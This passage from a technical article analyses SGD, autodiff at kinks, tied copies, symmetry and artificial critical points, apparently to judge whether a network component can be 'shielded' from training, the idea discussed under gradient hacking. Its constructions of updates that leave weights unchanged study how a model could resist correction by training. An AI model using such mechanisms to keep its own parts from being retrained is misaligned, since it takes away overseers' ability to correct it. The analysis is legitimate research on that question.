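Bolte and Pauwels used conservative gradients to analyse SGD as software actually performs it. The loss L is an average over the training examples, and αₖ is the learning rate, or step size, at step k. They assumed that:

- the loss on each example is locally Lipschitz and definable, and so is its conservative gradient;
- the step sizes αₖ shrink faster than 1/log k;
- the weights stay within some bounded region;
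- the computer performs exact arithmetic on real numbers.

A function is definable if its graph belongs to a class of sets that includes all semialgebraic ones and shares their finiteness properties. One such class also includes the graphs of exponentials and logarithms, so it covers the usual activation functions and classification losses. Mathematicians also call definable functions tame, and *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) describes deep learning in terms of them. Traoré proved a similar convergence theorem without assuming definability, for losses made of finitely many smooth pieces on regions of almost any shape. The theorem requires the pieces to have at least as many continuous derivatives as there are weights. The theory of conservative gradients does not cover discontinuous operations such as ranking, as Bolte and Pauwels acknowledged in their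 later paper.

Traoré also states that the step sizes must add up to infinity, a condition such results need. Steps of 1/k satisfy both requirements. Steps of 1/k² add up to about 1.64, so with bounded gradients the weights could travel only a limited distance and might stop anywhere.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, zero lies in the conservative gradient of the loss at every accumulation point of the weights, and the loss has the same value at all of them. (An accumulation point is one to which the weights come arbitrarily close again and again. The conservative gradient here is the convex hull of the average over all examples.)

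The proof first replaces the steps by continuous motion. Let the weights move with velocity −v, where v is an element of the conservative gradient at the current point. The chain rule along curves then gives

dL/dt = v · (−v) = −‖v‖²

so the loss falls whenever v is not zero. The calculation uses the particular v that autodiff returned, which is why the definition requires the chain rule for every element. The lecture notes from Purdue University go through the remaining steps. As the step sizes shrink, the path of SGD follows such continuous motions more and more closely over any fixed stretch of time, and the noise from random batches averages out. Definability ensures that the loss takes only finitely many values at critical points. SGD therefore cannot keep drifting through critical points at ever-changing levels of loss.

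The conclusion is weaker than ordinary convergence. The weights may keep moving forever along a connected set of critical points, and the theorem gives no convergence rate. Practical training also stops after finitely many steps, often with a learning rate that does not follow the required schedule.

### A weight that never moves

A network can satisfy every assumption of the theorem while one of its weights never changes. Let the altered unit compute w₂(ReLU(w₁x) + 1), and let there be two training examples: x = 1 with desired output 2, and x = 2 with desired output 3. The unit fits both exactly when w₁ = w₂ = 1. If training starts at w₁ = 0, with ReLU′(0) = 0, the output is w₂ for both examples and w₁ receives no update. SGD with suitably shrinking steps takes w₂ to 2.5, the best constant output, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Raising w₁ to 0.01 would lower this loss to about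 0.239, since the loss initially falls at a rate of 1.25 per unit increase in w₁.

The theorem holds in this example, since zero lies in the conservative gradient at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2.5. Zero also lies in the Clarke subdifferential there, because the slope of the loss in w₁ is 0 to the left of the kink and −1.25 to the right. SGD avoids artificial critical points with probability one from typical random starts, but that result does not exclude this point, because it satisfies Clarke's condition. That condition is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. Convergence theorems of this kind concern the gradient at the end of training. They do not guarantee that any particular component is updated along the way, or that a component is as good as it could be when the updates stop.

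### Momentum and Adam

Most large networks train with modified versions of SGD. Many optimizers use momentum, which replaces the current gradient G with a running average M, updated by M ← βM + (1 − β)G with a fixed β such as 0.9. Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, also divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients.

*Adam-family Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization with Convergence Guarantees* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended the convergence theorem to Adam and its relatives AdaBelief, AMSGrad, NAdam and Yogi. The theorem requires the optimizers' averages to cover increasingly long stretches of the past as the steps shrink, whereas PyTorch keeps the averaging settings fixed. In the paper's experiments, the two versions reached similar accuracy and training loss. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural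 networks* (2026) uses conservative gradients to analyse Adam for networks that must satisfy linear constraints.

*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves the first rate of convergence for the original form of Adam on nonsmooth losses. After T steps, a measure of distance from a critical point is at most proportional to T^(−2/13), so halving this bound takes about 90 times as many steps. Liu multiplies the learning rate by a random factor at each step and assumes that the loss has a gradient everywhere, though the gradient may change abruptly. The result therefore does not cover cases where autodiff returns a wrong value at a kink.

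Some optimizers can fail to converge when momentum is fixed. Lai, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum*, studied Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Muon keeps the singular directions of the momentum matrix but sets its nonzero singular values to 1. For every fixed momentum parameter β in [0, 1), they constructed a convex function that Muon fails to minimize from almost every starting point, even if its step sizes depend on all past gradients.

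The simplest case has β = 0 and the loss ¼|a + d| + |a − d|, where a and d are the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix. If a + d and a − d are both positive, the derivative is 1.25 for a and −0.75 for d. Muon turns these into 1 and −1, so a falls by as much as d rises, and a + d never changes, although reducing it would lower the loss. From almost every starting point, the weights never land on a kink, so autodiff returns the correct gradient at every step, and the optimizer alone shields this direction in weight space from training.

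Lai and colleagues traced the failure to the fixed β. If β rises towards 1 at a rate tied to the shrinking step sizes and the weights stay bounded, the conservative gradient again contains zero at Muon's accumulation points. According to their analysis, standard convolutional networks and transformers satisfy this theorem's conditions on the loss.

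## Tied copies of a component

Redundancy came up in all three online discussions about shielding. If either of two copies of a component is enough to produce an effect, removing one of them changes nothing, but one or both may still receive a gradient. Whether they do depends on the *combining function*, the operation that merges the copies' outputs into one value, and on the derivatives that autodiff returns for it when those outputs are equal.

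### The 2021 argument against redundancy

In the comments on *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, the first answer to the redundancy proposal was that gradient descent does not change weights one at a time, so robustness to a change in any single weight guarantees little. A later comment offered a proof. Let a and b be the outputs of the two copies and C(a, b) the combining function. The proof has three premises:

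1. C is continuous everywhere and differentiable except at countably many points.
2. C sends no gradient to either copy when they agree, so ∂C/∂a = ∂C/∂b = 0 wherever a = b.
3. The copies' common value matters, so C(x, x) ≠ C(y, y) for some x and y.

Now let g(x) = C(x, x). Raising x raises both inputs together, so the ordinary chain rule gives

g′(x) = ∂C/∂a + ∂C/∂b = 0

for every x. A function whose derivative is zero everywhere is constant, so C(x, x) = C(y, y) for all x and y, which contradicts premise 3.

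The proof's author justified premise 3 by saying that C would otherwise not depend on the copies at all. Another participant objected that C could still depend on them when they differ. For example, (a − b)² is zero and passes no gradient to either copy when the two are equal, whatever their common value, but it is positive when they differ. The author replied that the output would still not depend on the copies while they are equal, which is a problem if the scheme is supposed to protect many kinds of functions. A pair merged by (a − b)² is also of little interest under the definition of a shielded component, because it contributes a constant 0 while the copies are equal.

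Premise 2 is a strong condition because it must hold for every common value. The argument does not apply to a combining function that is flat over only a range of values, and the function's zero gradients in that range are correct.

Premise 1 is the one that real networks violate. If it holds, the argument is sound despite the countably many exceptions, because a continuous function whose derivative is zero at all but countably many points is still constant. But max(a, b) has a kink at every point of the line a = b, which is where the argument takes its derivatives. For max, g(x) = x, which has slope 1, but neither partial derivative exists on the line, so the right-hand side of the equation for g′(x) is undefined. Allowing exceptions on any set of measure zero would admit max, but the proof would still rely on derivatives that don't exist.

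### Repairing the proof

The chain rule along curves holds at kinks as well, so it can replace the missing partial derivatives. Let both inputs follow the curve γ(t) = (t, t), whose velocity is (1, 1). If D is a conservative gradient of C in the sense of Bolte and Pauwels, then at almost every t, every pair (p, q) in D(t, t) satisfies

p + q = (p, q) · (1, 1) = d/dt C(t, t) = g′(t).

Autodiff returns such a pair whenever every operation in the program has a suitable derivative rule. The two derivatives therefore add up to g′(x) at almost every common value x, whatever the tie rule. For max and min the sum is 1, and the tie rule affects only how it is divided between the copies.

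Suppose that autodiff nevertheless returned zero for both copies at almost every common value. Then g′ would be zero almost everywhere. The theory of conservative gradients requires C to be locally Lipschitz, so g is too, and the change in a locally Lipschitz function between two points equals the integral of its derivative. Hence g would be constant, as the 2021 proof concluded. Continuity alone would not be enough, because the Cantor function, which the original post mentions for this reason, is continuous and rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

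The same sum appears in the gradients of the weights. Let the copies have identical weights and a common output f, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to C. The gradient for a weight w in one copy is δ · p · ∂f/∂w, and the gradient for its counterpart in the other is δ · q · ∂f/∂w. These add up to δ · g′(f) · ∂f/∂w. With max or min, this total equals the gradient w would have in a network with only one copy. Duplicating the component therefore does not reduce the total gradient, although one copy can receive none of it.

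### Where the sum can fail

The repaired result says "almost every", and the exceptions can be real. Consider the program

relu(a) − relu(−a) + relu(b − a)

The first two terms add up to a, so the program computes a + relu(b − a), which is max(a, b). At a tie other than zero, autodiff with relu′(0) = 0 returns (1, 0), which has the correct total. At a = b = 0, all three units are at their kinks, and autodiff returns (0, 0). This is the only tie at which it does so. (It also returns (0, 0) when a is exactly 0 and b is negative, where the true gradient is (1, 0).)

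The exception shields a pair of copies only if both output exactly zero on every training example. The copies w₁x and w₂x would do so if w₁ = w₂ = 0, and neither weight would then ever change. If the copies' common output varies with the input, they would receive a gradient on every example where that output is not zero. By Lewis and Tian's structure theorem, a semialgebraic combining function has exceptions at no more than finitely many common output values.

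A rule for max that passes no gradient to either input at a tie causes a more serious problem, because it is not a selection from any conservative gradient of max. Along the curve (t, t), the maximum rises at rate 1, but the rule gives (0, 0) · (1, 1) = 0 at every t. The theorem about programs therefore does not apply to a program that contains this rule. Both copies would be shielded from training whenever they are equal, even though their common value determines the output. The frameworks' built-in rules for max and min do not have this fault, and the repaired proof depends on that.

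### Two copies under max and min

In the smallest example, the two copies are single weights, u and v, which both start at 2. The output y is either max(u, v) or min(u, v), and the desired output is 1. The loss is ½(y − 1)², so its derivative with respect to y is y − 1, which is 1 at the start. The step size is 0.1. The table gives u and v after various numbers of steps.

| Combining function | Gradient at a tie | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 20 steps |
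|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | half to each | 1.95, 1.95 | 1.903, 1.903 | 1.815, 1.815 | 1.358, 1.358 |
| max | all to u | 1.9, 2 | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.81, 1.81 | 1.349, 1.349 |
| min | half to each | 1.95, 1.95 | 1.903, 1.903 | 1.815, 1.815 | 1.358, 1.358 |
| min | all to u | 1.9, 2 | 1.81, 2 | 1.656, 2 | 1.122, 2 |
| max or min | none to either | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

When the gradient is split evenly between the two weights, the distance from the target shrinks by 5 per cent per step. The weights stay equal, so max and min behave identically.

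With max and a single winner, the first step takes u to 1.9 and leaves v at 2. The output is still 2, but it now comes from v alone, so the second step takes v to 1.9 as well. The copies then tie again and the cycle repeats. Every two steps reduce the distance by 10 per cent, about as much as two steps of the even split (9.75 per cent). The copies also alternate without an exact tie. From u = 2 and v = 1.99, the first step takes u to 1.9 and the second takes v to 1.891, so u receives the next gradient. Under max, a backup copy protects the output for one step before receiving the gradient itself.

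With min and a single winner, u falls to 1.9 and is now the smaller of the two, so it also receives the whole gradient at every later step, while v stays at 2. v has escaped training, but its zero gradient is correct, because min(u, v) equals u from the first step on and v no longer affects the output. If later training data required an output of 3, however, u would rise, and as soon as it passed 2, v would be the smaller value, so it would determine the output and start to receive gradients.

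Max behaves the same way when the loss pushes the output up as min does when the loss pushes it down. In general, a single-winner rule leaves a copy untrained only when the update moves the winner further into the lead. In a real network, the copies' outputs also vary between examples, so once the copies differ, each trains on the examples for which it supplies the output.

Only the last row of the table contains a shielded pair. In that row, the loss stays at 0.5 forever, although lowering both weights together would immediately reduce it.

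Redundancy can still slow training. When k tied copies split the gradient evenly, each receives 1/k of it. At a step size of 0.1, a single weight halves its distance from the target in about 7 steps, while 100 tied copies take about 690. Adam would remove most of this delay because it rescales each weight's step, which cancels a constant factor of 1/k.

### Why identical copies stay identical

Under the even split, u and v stay equal throughout training, so the network stays at the kink of max even though the kink has measure zero. The second of the three claims that shielding by a kink requires is therefore true. The third is false, because the derivatives that autodiff returns at the kink are not both zero.

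The even split does hide the difference between the copies. Suppose the desired output is 3 instead of 1. Raising u and lowering v by the same small amount would raise the maximum and lower the loss, and so would the opposite change. The computed derivative for such a change is −½ + ½ = 0, so training never separates the copies, but it still reaches the target by raising both.

Copies also stay together in smooth networks, where the zero derivative with respect to their difference is correct. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two parts that can be swapped without changing the loss: L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(θ₂, θ₁). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ₁ shows that the gradient for the first part at (θ₁, θ₂) equals the gradient for the second part at (θ₂, θ₁). If θ₁ = θ₂, these are the same point, so the two parts receive the same gradient. Ziyin (2023) proved this in *Symmetry Induces Structure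 and Constraint of Learning* as a special case of a theorem about reflections. When the loss is symmetric about a mirror in weight space, the gradient at any point on the mirror lies within it, so neither gradient descent nor the noise from random batches can move the weights off it.

Mirror symmetry keeps the difference between tied copies at zero, but their shared value still trains normally. One of Ziyin's examples is the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²), where γ is the strength of weight decay. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0, both weights rise together and settle at 1/(2 + γ), which is 0.5 without weight decay.

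Keeping weights equal can nevertheless prevent a network from fitting its data. Suppose a network computes w₂w₁x and has a single example, x = 1, with a desired output of −1, so that the loss is (w₁w₂ + 1)². Swapping the weights doesn't change the loss. If both start at 0.5, they stay equal, so their product can't become negative, and they shrink towards 0, where the loss is 1. If the starting values instead differ by one millionth and the step size is 0.1, the difference grows by 20 to 25 per cent per step at first. Within a hundred steps, the weights are close to 1 and −1 and the loss is close to 0. The equal weights approach a saddle point, where the loss has a minimum along the line w₁ = w₂ and a local maximum perpendicular to it.

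### How far the symmetry result extends

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) states the result for individual neurons. If two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, they remain identical under SGD for any batch size, learning rate and sequence of batches. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 9,900 pairs to which this could apply. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) restates the result for the continuous-time model of SGD that theorists often use, provided the per-example gradients are bounded and Lipschitz.

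*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves that equal neurons receive equal updates under any rule that treats neurons interchangeably. This includes Adam, provided that its running averages for the two neurons are also equal. The paper also shows that if two neurons are a distance d apart, their distance after one step is between (1 − ηK)d and (1 + ηK)d, where η is the learning rate and K is a bound on how quickly the updates vary with the weights. Identical neurons therefore stay identical at any learning rate, because the upper bound is zero when d is zero. Distinct neurons can't merge completely while η is below 1/K, because the lower bound is then positive.

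To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST, starting with its neurons on the surface of a sphere, and counted the connected pieces, loops and cavities in the resulting cloud of neurons. Averaged over ten runs, the counts stayed the same at a small learning rate and changed at a large one. The network learned the task at both rates, so it had moved away from its starting point even at the small one. They did no large-scale experiments.

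Whether these results carry over to max depends on whether the tie rule treats the two inputs interchangeably, as an even split does. In the table, u and v separated after one step because the rule always favours the first input. The bounds on distance also assume that updates change gradually with the weights, but updates jump at a kink.

In two-layer networks with generic analytic activation functions, which are very smooth and do not include ReLU, interchangeable parts are the only feature of the architecture that can hold weights in place regardless of the data. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) showed this in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They proved that every set of weights that training in continuous time can never leave, whatever the data and the loss, comes from symmetries. For two neurons with an exponential activation, the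 only such sets are the whole weight space, the set where the neurons are identical, and the set where they are not.

For deeper networks, Zhao and colleagues found a family of sets that comes closer to a shield. In these sets, some neurons in several consecutive hidden layers have zero biases, and all their connections to the rest of the network are zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, these neurons output only zeros and the weights among them never change, so a network could carry an arbitrary block of weights through training. In the two-weight network with w₂ = 0, the first update to w₂ restored the connection, but here the incoming and outgoing connections are both zero, so neither receives a gradient. However, a block protected this way has no effect on the network's output.

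### Copied and constant starting weights

Random initialization produces identical neurons with probability zero, so exact ties mostly come from engineers deliberately copying weights, usually to initialize a large network from a smaller trained one.

A common method duplicates each neuron and divides its outgoing weights between the copies, so that the larger network computes the same function as the smaller one. *LEMON* (2023) describes how a neuron with outgoing weight v can be split into copies with weights αv and βv, for any α and β that add up to 1. If α = β, the copies learn the same representation from then on. Otherwise, they diverge at the first step, because the gradient that reaches each copy is proportional to its outgoing weight.

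*SPARKLING* (2026) calls the equal case a "symmetry lock". The copies receive identical gradients, and if their momentum in AdamW (a version of Adam) also starts identical, they stay equal throughout training. Muon doesn't break the lock either, because orthogonalizing a momentum matrix with two identical blocks of columns keeps those blocks identical. *μpscaling small models* (2026) therefore adds a little random noise to the copied weights, which may raise the initial loss. The same problem arises when engineers turn an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, where each input passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. According to *Marco-MoE* (2026), experts copied from the same layer do not specialize easily, and recent methods add noise to them or reinitialize parts of them.

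In practice, duplicates do not always stay identical. *Scaling Smart* (2024) started language models from duplicated weights and tracked the cosine similarity between the duplicates. It started at 1 in every layer and later fell, which suggested that the model was using its parameter space.

In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) measured how little it takes to separate the copies. They built ConstNet, a deep image network in which all features in a layer start identical. Its first layer averages the colour channels into identical copies. Almost all other weights start at zero, and skip connections carry the signal past them. They trained the network for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

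| Starting weights | Source of randomness in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random | ordinary GPU arithmetic | 95.40% |
| identical features | ordinary GPU arithmetic | 95.37% |
| identical features | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| identical features | none (deterministic arithmetic) | 24.79% |

The second row shows training without deliberately added noise. A graphics processor adds the terms of a matrix product in an order that varies from run to run, and because each addition rounds its result, the order slightly affects the sum. These differences were enough to break a symmetry that would otherwise have lasted throughout training. The deterministic network still did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, which fits the theory that copies train their shared value even when they cannot separate.

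Networks with identical features, which relied on rounding, were typically a few epochs behind randomly initialized ones. On some hardware, they stayed at 10 per cent accuracy for an unpredictable number of epochs before they began to learn. They also failed completely at high learning rates that worked for randomly initialized networks.

Blumenfeld and colleagues also found a way to make the symmetry harder to break. In a second network, LeakyNet, they could start each of 13 convolutional layers either as an identity, which passes every channel on separately, or as an average over all channels, which erases small differences between them. Accuracy was 94.05 per cent with identity layers only, and fell to 87.85 per cent with five averaging layers, 44.89 per cent with seven and 29.77 per cent with thirteen. Random differences still arose, but the averaging layers kept them from spreading.

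Backpropagation alone can, in principle, separate neurons that start with the same incoming weights, because their connections to the output may differ. But when Blumenfeld and colleagues started groups of hidden neurons with the same incoming weights in a small network on MNIST, accuracy fell as the number of distinct neurons decreased. In some cases, keeping the duplicates did more harm than removing them. Adding a little noise to the starting weights prevented this drop in accuracy.

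### Noise and weight decay pull neurons together

Weight decay is one way training can also bring initially different neurons close to a tie. Ziyin proved that with enough weight decay, replacing two interchangeable parts with two copies of their average always lowers the total loss. When Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the neurons of the second-to-last layer formed blocks with highly correlated activity. Such blocks were rare without weight decay.

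The other cause is the noise in SGD, which can pull nearly tied copies together. Near a tie, each batch multiplies the difference between two neurons by some factor. Suppose that the factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.8, so over many steps the difference almost certainly shrinks towards zero. This happens when the average logarithm of the factor is negative, and large learning rates can make it negative even where the loss by itself would push the neurons apart. Chen and colleagues showed that this effect can make SGD settle at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss.

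Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in two image networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 for a million. Both used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, because ReLU has further symmetries that would have complicated the comparison. Several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, while batch size had no simple effect. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1 for longer before lowering it to 0.01, the number of distinct neurons fell further and the final accuracy rose, so the merging seems to have helped the networks generalize.

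The neurons in these clusters are only approximately tied. Chen and colleagues counted two neurons as identical if they differed by no more than 10 per cent of their size, and neurons that differ by that much still receive different gradients. But the closer two neurons are, the longer they take to separate when conditions change. Ziyin attributes loss of plasticity, the declining ability of some networks to learn new tasks after old ones, to symmetries of this kind. In an experiment with linear regression on a sequence of tasks, an ordinary model kept its ability to learn, while a model with an added symmetry lost it. Ziyin proposed two remedies, and both restored learning. One adds a small fixed random number to each weight, which removes the symmetry, and the other adds noise to the gradients.

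## Artificial critical points and whether SGD avoids them

Tied copies can stay at a kink throughout training and still receive a gradient. At an *artificial critical point*, however, autodiff can return zero even though zero is not in the Clarke subdifferential of the loss, a broad generalization of the derivative. The weights may then stop changing where a small move in some direction would still reduce the loss.

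The standard example is the identity program from above, relu(w) − relu(−w), whose computed derivative at w = 0 is 0 instead of 1. Let w be the only weight and let the loss be ½(y − 1)², where y is the program's output and 1 is the desired output. At w = 0 the true derivative of the loss with respect to w is −1, but autodiff computes 0 because it multiplies the loss's derivative with respect to y by the program's computed derivative, so w does not move. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 from four starting points.

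| Start | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| −0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| −1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training succeeds from a start just a millionth away from zero on either side. The run in the last row starts well away from the kink, where autodiff returns the correct derivative, but its first step lands exactly on 0. Other starting points reach 0 after more steps, such as −0.235 (to three decimals) after two and −0.372 after three. There are infinitely many such bad starts, but they are isolated points with zero total length, so a start drawn from a continuous distribution avoids all of them with probability one.

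### Why random starts avoid these points

Bolte and Pauwels proved that the same holds for a very large class of programs. They set the step size at step k to cαₖ, where αₖ is a fixed schedule and c is a scale between 0 and 1, and assume the same conditions on step sizes and boundedness as before. Then, for almost every c and almost every starting point, with probability one over the random batches, every accumulation point of the weights is Clarke critical (zero lies in the Clarke subdifferential of the loss).

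The proof runs the argument from the table backwards. While the weights stay within one smooth piece of a batch's loss f, a step with step size γ is the map

Φ(w) = w − γ∇f(w)

The kinks form a thin set, meaning one without volume. A random start has a positive probability of reaching a kink after one step only if Φ maps a region with volume into that set. This requires Φ's matrix of derivatives, I − γH, to be non-invertible throughout such a region, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. The matrix is non-invertible where 1/γ is an eigenvalue of H. For functions built from the usual operations, this happens only on a thin set for all but finitely many values of γ.

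There are finitely many possible batches and finitely many smooth pieces, so the starting points from which SGD reaches a kink within k steps form a finite union of measure-zero sets. The union over all k also has measure zero. From any other starting point, SGD never reaches a kink, and autodiff returns the true gradient at every step.

The weights also cannot converge to an artificial critical point without landing on it. Zero is not in the Clarke subdifferential at such a point, and because that set is convex, there is a single direction in which all gradients near the point have a positive component. A run that uses only true gradients therefore drifts steadily in the opposite direction and leaves.

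The scale c matters because some step sizes can take w to an artificial critical point from every starting point. Suppose that the identity program has two training examples, with desired outputs 0 and 2, and that each batch contains one of them. The best weight is 1. With the schedule αₖ = 1/k and c = 1, the first step size is 1, so the first update sets w to the desired output of the example drawn. In half of all runs that output is 0, and w stays there. For any c below 1, almost no starting point leads to 0.

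Bolte and Pauwels proved that artificial critical points form finitely many connected pieces, each with zero volume and constant loss, and that none of these points is a local minimum or maximum. *Nonsmooth nonconvex stochastic heavy ball* (2023) derives a similar avoidance result for SGD with momentum, again for randomized starting points.

### What the theorem assumes

The start must be random, because a theorem about almost every start does not guarantee anything about a particular one. *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman, 2020) gives an example in which SGD started at 0 never moves. There are two training examples. The loss on the first is 2x for negative x and 0 otherwise, and the loss on the second is 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The average loss is x, which has slope 1 everywhere, but if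 the differentiation rule returns 0 at the kink in each loss, the average gradient computed there is 0.

These two losses are −2relu(−x) and 2relu(x), so their average is the identity program again, with its two halves split across two training examples. Each returned zero is a valid element of the Clarke subdifferential for its own example, and the error arises only when SGD averages them. *Subgradient sampling for nonsmooth nonconvex minimization* (2022) states more generally that sampling and backpropagation each create artificial critical points on their own.

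Practical learning-rate schedules often violate the theorem's conditions. Kumar (2024) pointed out in *GD doesn't make the cut* that many training scripts multiply the learning rate by a constant factor below 1 at fixed intervals. The step sizes then have a finite sum, so the weights might stop before they reach any critical point. But the part of the proof showing that the run avoids the kinks doesn't require an infinite sum, only that the schedule avoids the finitely many exceptional step sizes.

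The assumption of exact arithmetic is harder to drop. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero, so a statement about almost every real number could be false for every number a computer can store. For some specially constructed programs, autodiff is wrong at all of these numbers. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) also shows that rounding lets networks produce combinations of outputs and computed gradients that are impossible in exact arithmetic.

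### Constant step sizes

Many training runs keep the learning rate constant for long stretches. The weights then usually keep fluctuating instead of converging, so the most one can prove is that they end up near critical points. Bianchi and colleagues proved such a result for SGD. If the initial weights are random and the step size lies outside a set of measure zero, then with probability one no step meets a kink, so two frameworks with different conventions at kinks would produce the same sequence of weights. Under further conditions that keep the weights from escaping to infinity, the probability that they are far from a Clarke critical point late in training tends to zero as the step size does.

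The exceptional step sizes arise for the same reason as before. For the loss ½x², a step size of 1 moves every starting point to 0 in one step, so the position no longer has a continuous distribution. With any other positive step size, a continuous distribution stays continuous.

*Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2024) allows the gradient to contain a persistent error of size up to ε, such as the error from low-precision arithmetic. For gradient descent without random batches and with small constant steps, the weights eventually stay within a distance of about Cε^ρ of the Clarke critical points, where C and ρ depend on the loss. The result applies only when ε is small, and the error from an incorrect zero at a kink may not be small. In the identity example, the error is as large as the gradient itself, so the result does not apply and training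 again relies on the random start.

### Critical points that are not minima

Clarke critical points include minima, but also points from which the loss falls steeply. Li (2026), in *Nonminimizing Attraction of Stochastic Subgradient Methods on Semialgebraic Functions*, showed that random starts and noise do not always prevent SGD from converging to such points, although they do prevent it from converging to non-minimizing critical points of typical smooth losses.

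Li constructed a loss with two weights for which SGD converges to the origin, although the loss decreases in a straight line from the origin in some directions. SGD converges there from every starting point in a small disc, for every sequence of random perturbations up to a chosen size. The loss is smooth at every point SGD reaches, so autodiff returns the true gradient, whose length never falls below a fixed positive number.

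The updates nevertheless keep the weights near the origin, because they nearly cancel. Near the origin, the gradient of Li's function depends only on the direction of the weights. Each step moves the weights from near one half-axis to near the next, and after four steps they are back near the first. Their distance from the origin stays proportional to the step size, so it shrinks to zero as the step size does. Training in continuous time would escape from the same starts, because it would turn gradually from one half-axis towards the next and pass through directions in which the loss falls.

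Independently, Li and Hu (2026), in *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points*, found a similar example with a cycle of two points. They also proved that Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, prevents convergence to points of this kind. Both examples show that a run can be consistent with every convergence theorem, avoid every kink and still end at a poor setting of the weights. Neither is a shielded component in the usual sense, because the weights keep receiving gradients that do not shrink to zero, even though the steps do.

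### One bias per neuron

The theorems so far show that kinks are harmless because training avoids them. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) instead proves a result about the kinks themselves, for networks in which every neuron has its own bias, a trainable number added to the neuron's input before the activation function. For a single training input, autodiff returns the true derivative of such a network at every setting of the weights where one exists, not just at almost every such setting.

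The reason is that a bias can move one neuron across its kink without directly moving any other neuron in its layer. Suppose that a ReLU neuron has an input of exactly 0, and that the later layers turn each unit of its output into d units of the network's output. Raising the bias slightly changes the network's output at rate d, while lowering it changes nothing. If the network has a derivative at this point, the two rates must agree, so d is 0. Autodiff then multiplies ReLU′(0) by 0, and the convention for ReLU′(0) makes no difference. (The full proof also has to deal with neurons in later layers that are at their own kinks.)

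This argument does not apply to the identity program because the program has no biases. Its single weight moves both ReLU units at once, and their kinks cancel, leaving a differentiable function whose derivative autodiff gets wrong.

Lee and colleagues proved that where a network with biases has no derivative, autodiff returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential. Their proof requires autodiff to use the slope from one side of each activation function's kink, which for ReLU is 0 or 1. A small change to the biases can then move each neuron to that side, so the computed gradient is a limit of true gradients at nearby parameter values.

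The result also gives a quick test for whether such a network has a derivative at its current weights. The derivative fails to exist exactly when some neuron is at a kink and autodiff returns a nonzero derivative with respect to that neuron's output. For networks in general, deciding whether the derivative exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

Without biases, errors can occur, but Lee and colleagues bounded how common they are. They counted settings of the weights that a computer can store, while still assuming exact arithmetic in the calculation itself. For fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases, the share of settings at which autodiff returns a wrong derivative is at most

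number of neurons / number of storable values per weight

The count behind this bound is simple. Fix all weights except one that feeds a given neuron through a nonzero input. At most one value of the remaining weight puts the neuron exactly at its kink. (If all of the neuron's inputs are zero, the proof has to count the settings that make them zero instead.)

With a million neurons and 32-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, the bound is about 0.02 per cent. With 16-bit weights there are only 65,536 values, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent and gives no information. The bound can't be tightened much in general, because for some networks the true value is at least a thirteenth of it. The bound also counts all storable settings equally, but training does not visit them at random.

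### A valid zero that still stops training

Adding biases to the identity program shows how little a correct answer can mean at a kink. Let the network compute

relu(w + b₁) − relu(−w + b₂)

with the same loss as before, and let all three weights start at 0. Autodiff returns 0 for each of them. This zero now lies in the Clarke subdifferential. If both biases were slightly negative and w were 0, neither unit would be active, and the true gradient would be exactly zero. Such points exist arbitrarily close to the origin.

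The biases make the origin a Clarke critical point instead of an artificial one, but gradient descent still never leaves it. Raising w alone to 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49, and the partial derivative of the loss with respect to w is −1. Autodiff returns 0 for this derivative, which does not contradict the theorem because the network is not differentiable there with respect to all three weights together. The zero is still incorrect by the definition used for shielding, since a small change in w alters the loss to first order.

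The biases also create a new way to get stuck. The original program had a single bad point, but if both biases are −0.01, the network is flat for every w between −0.01 and 0.01, and autodiff correctly returns zero throughout that range.

### Minibatches and max pooling

Real training averages the gradient over a minibatch of examples, and many image networks share one bias among several neurons. *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?* (Park, Chun and Lee, 2024) extends the bias results to both cases. It also allows residual connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, and allows the derivative used at a kink to be any element of the activation function's Clarke subdifferential.

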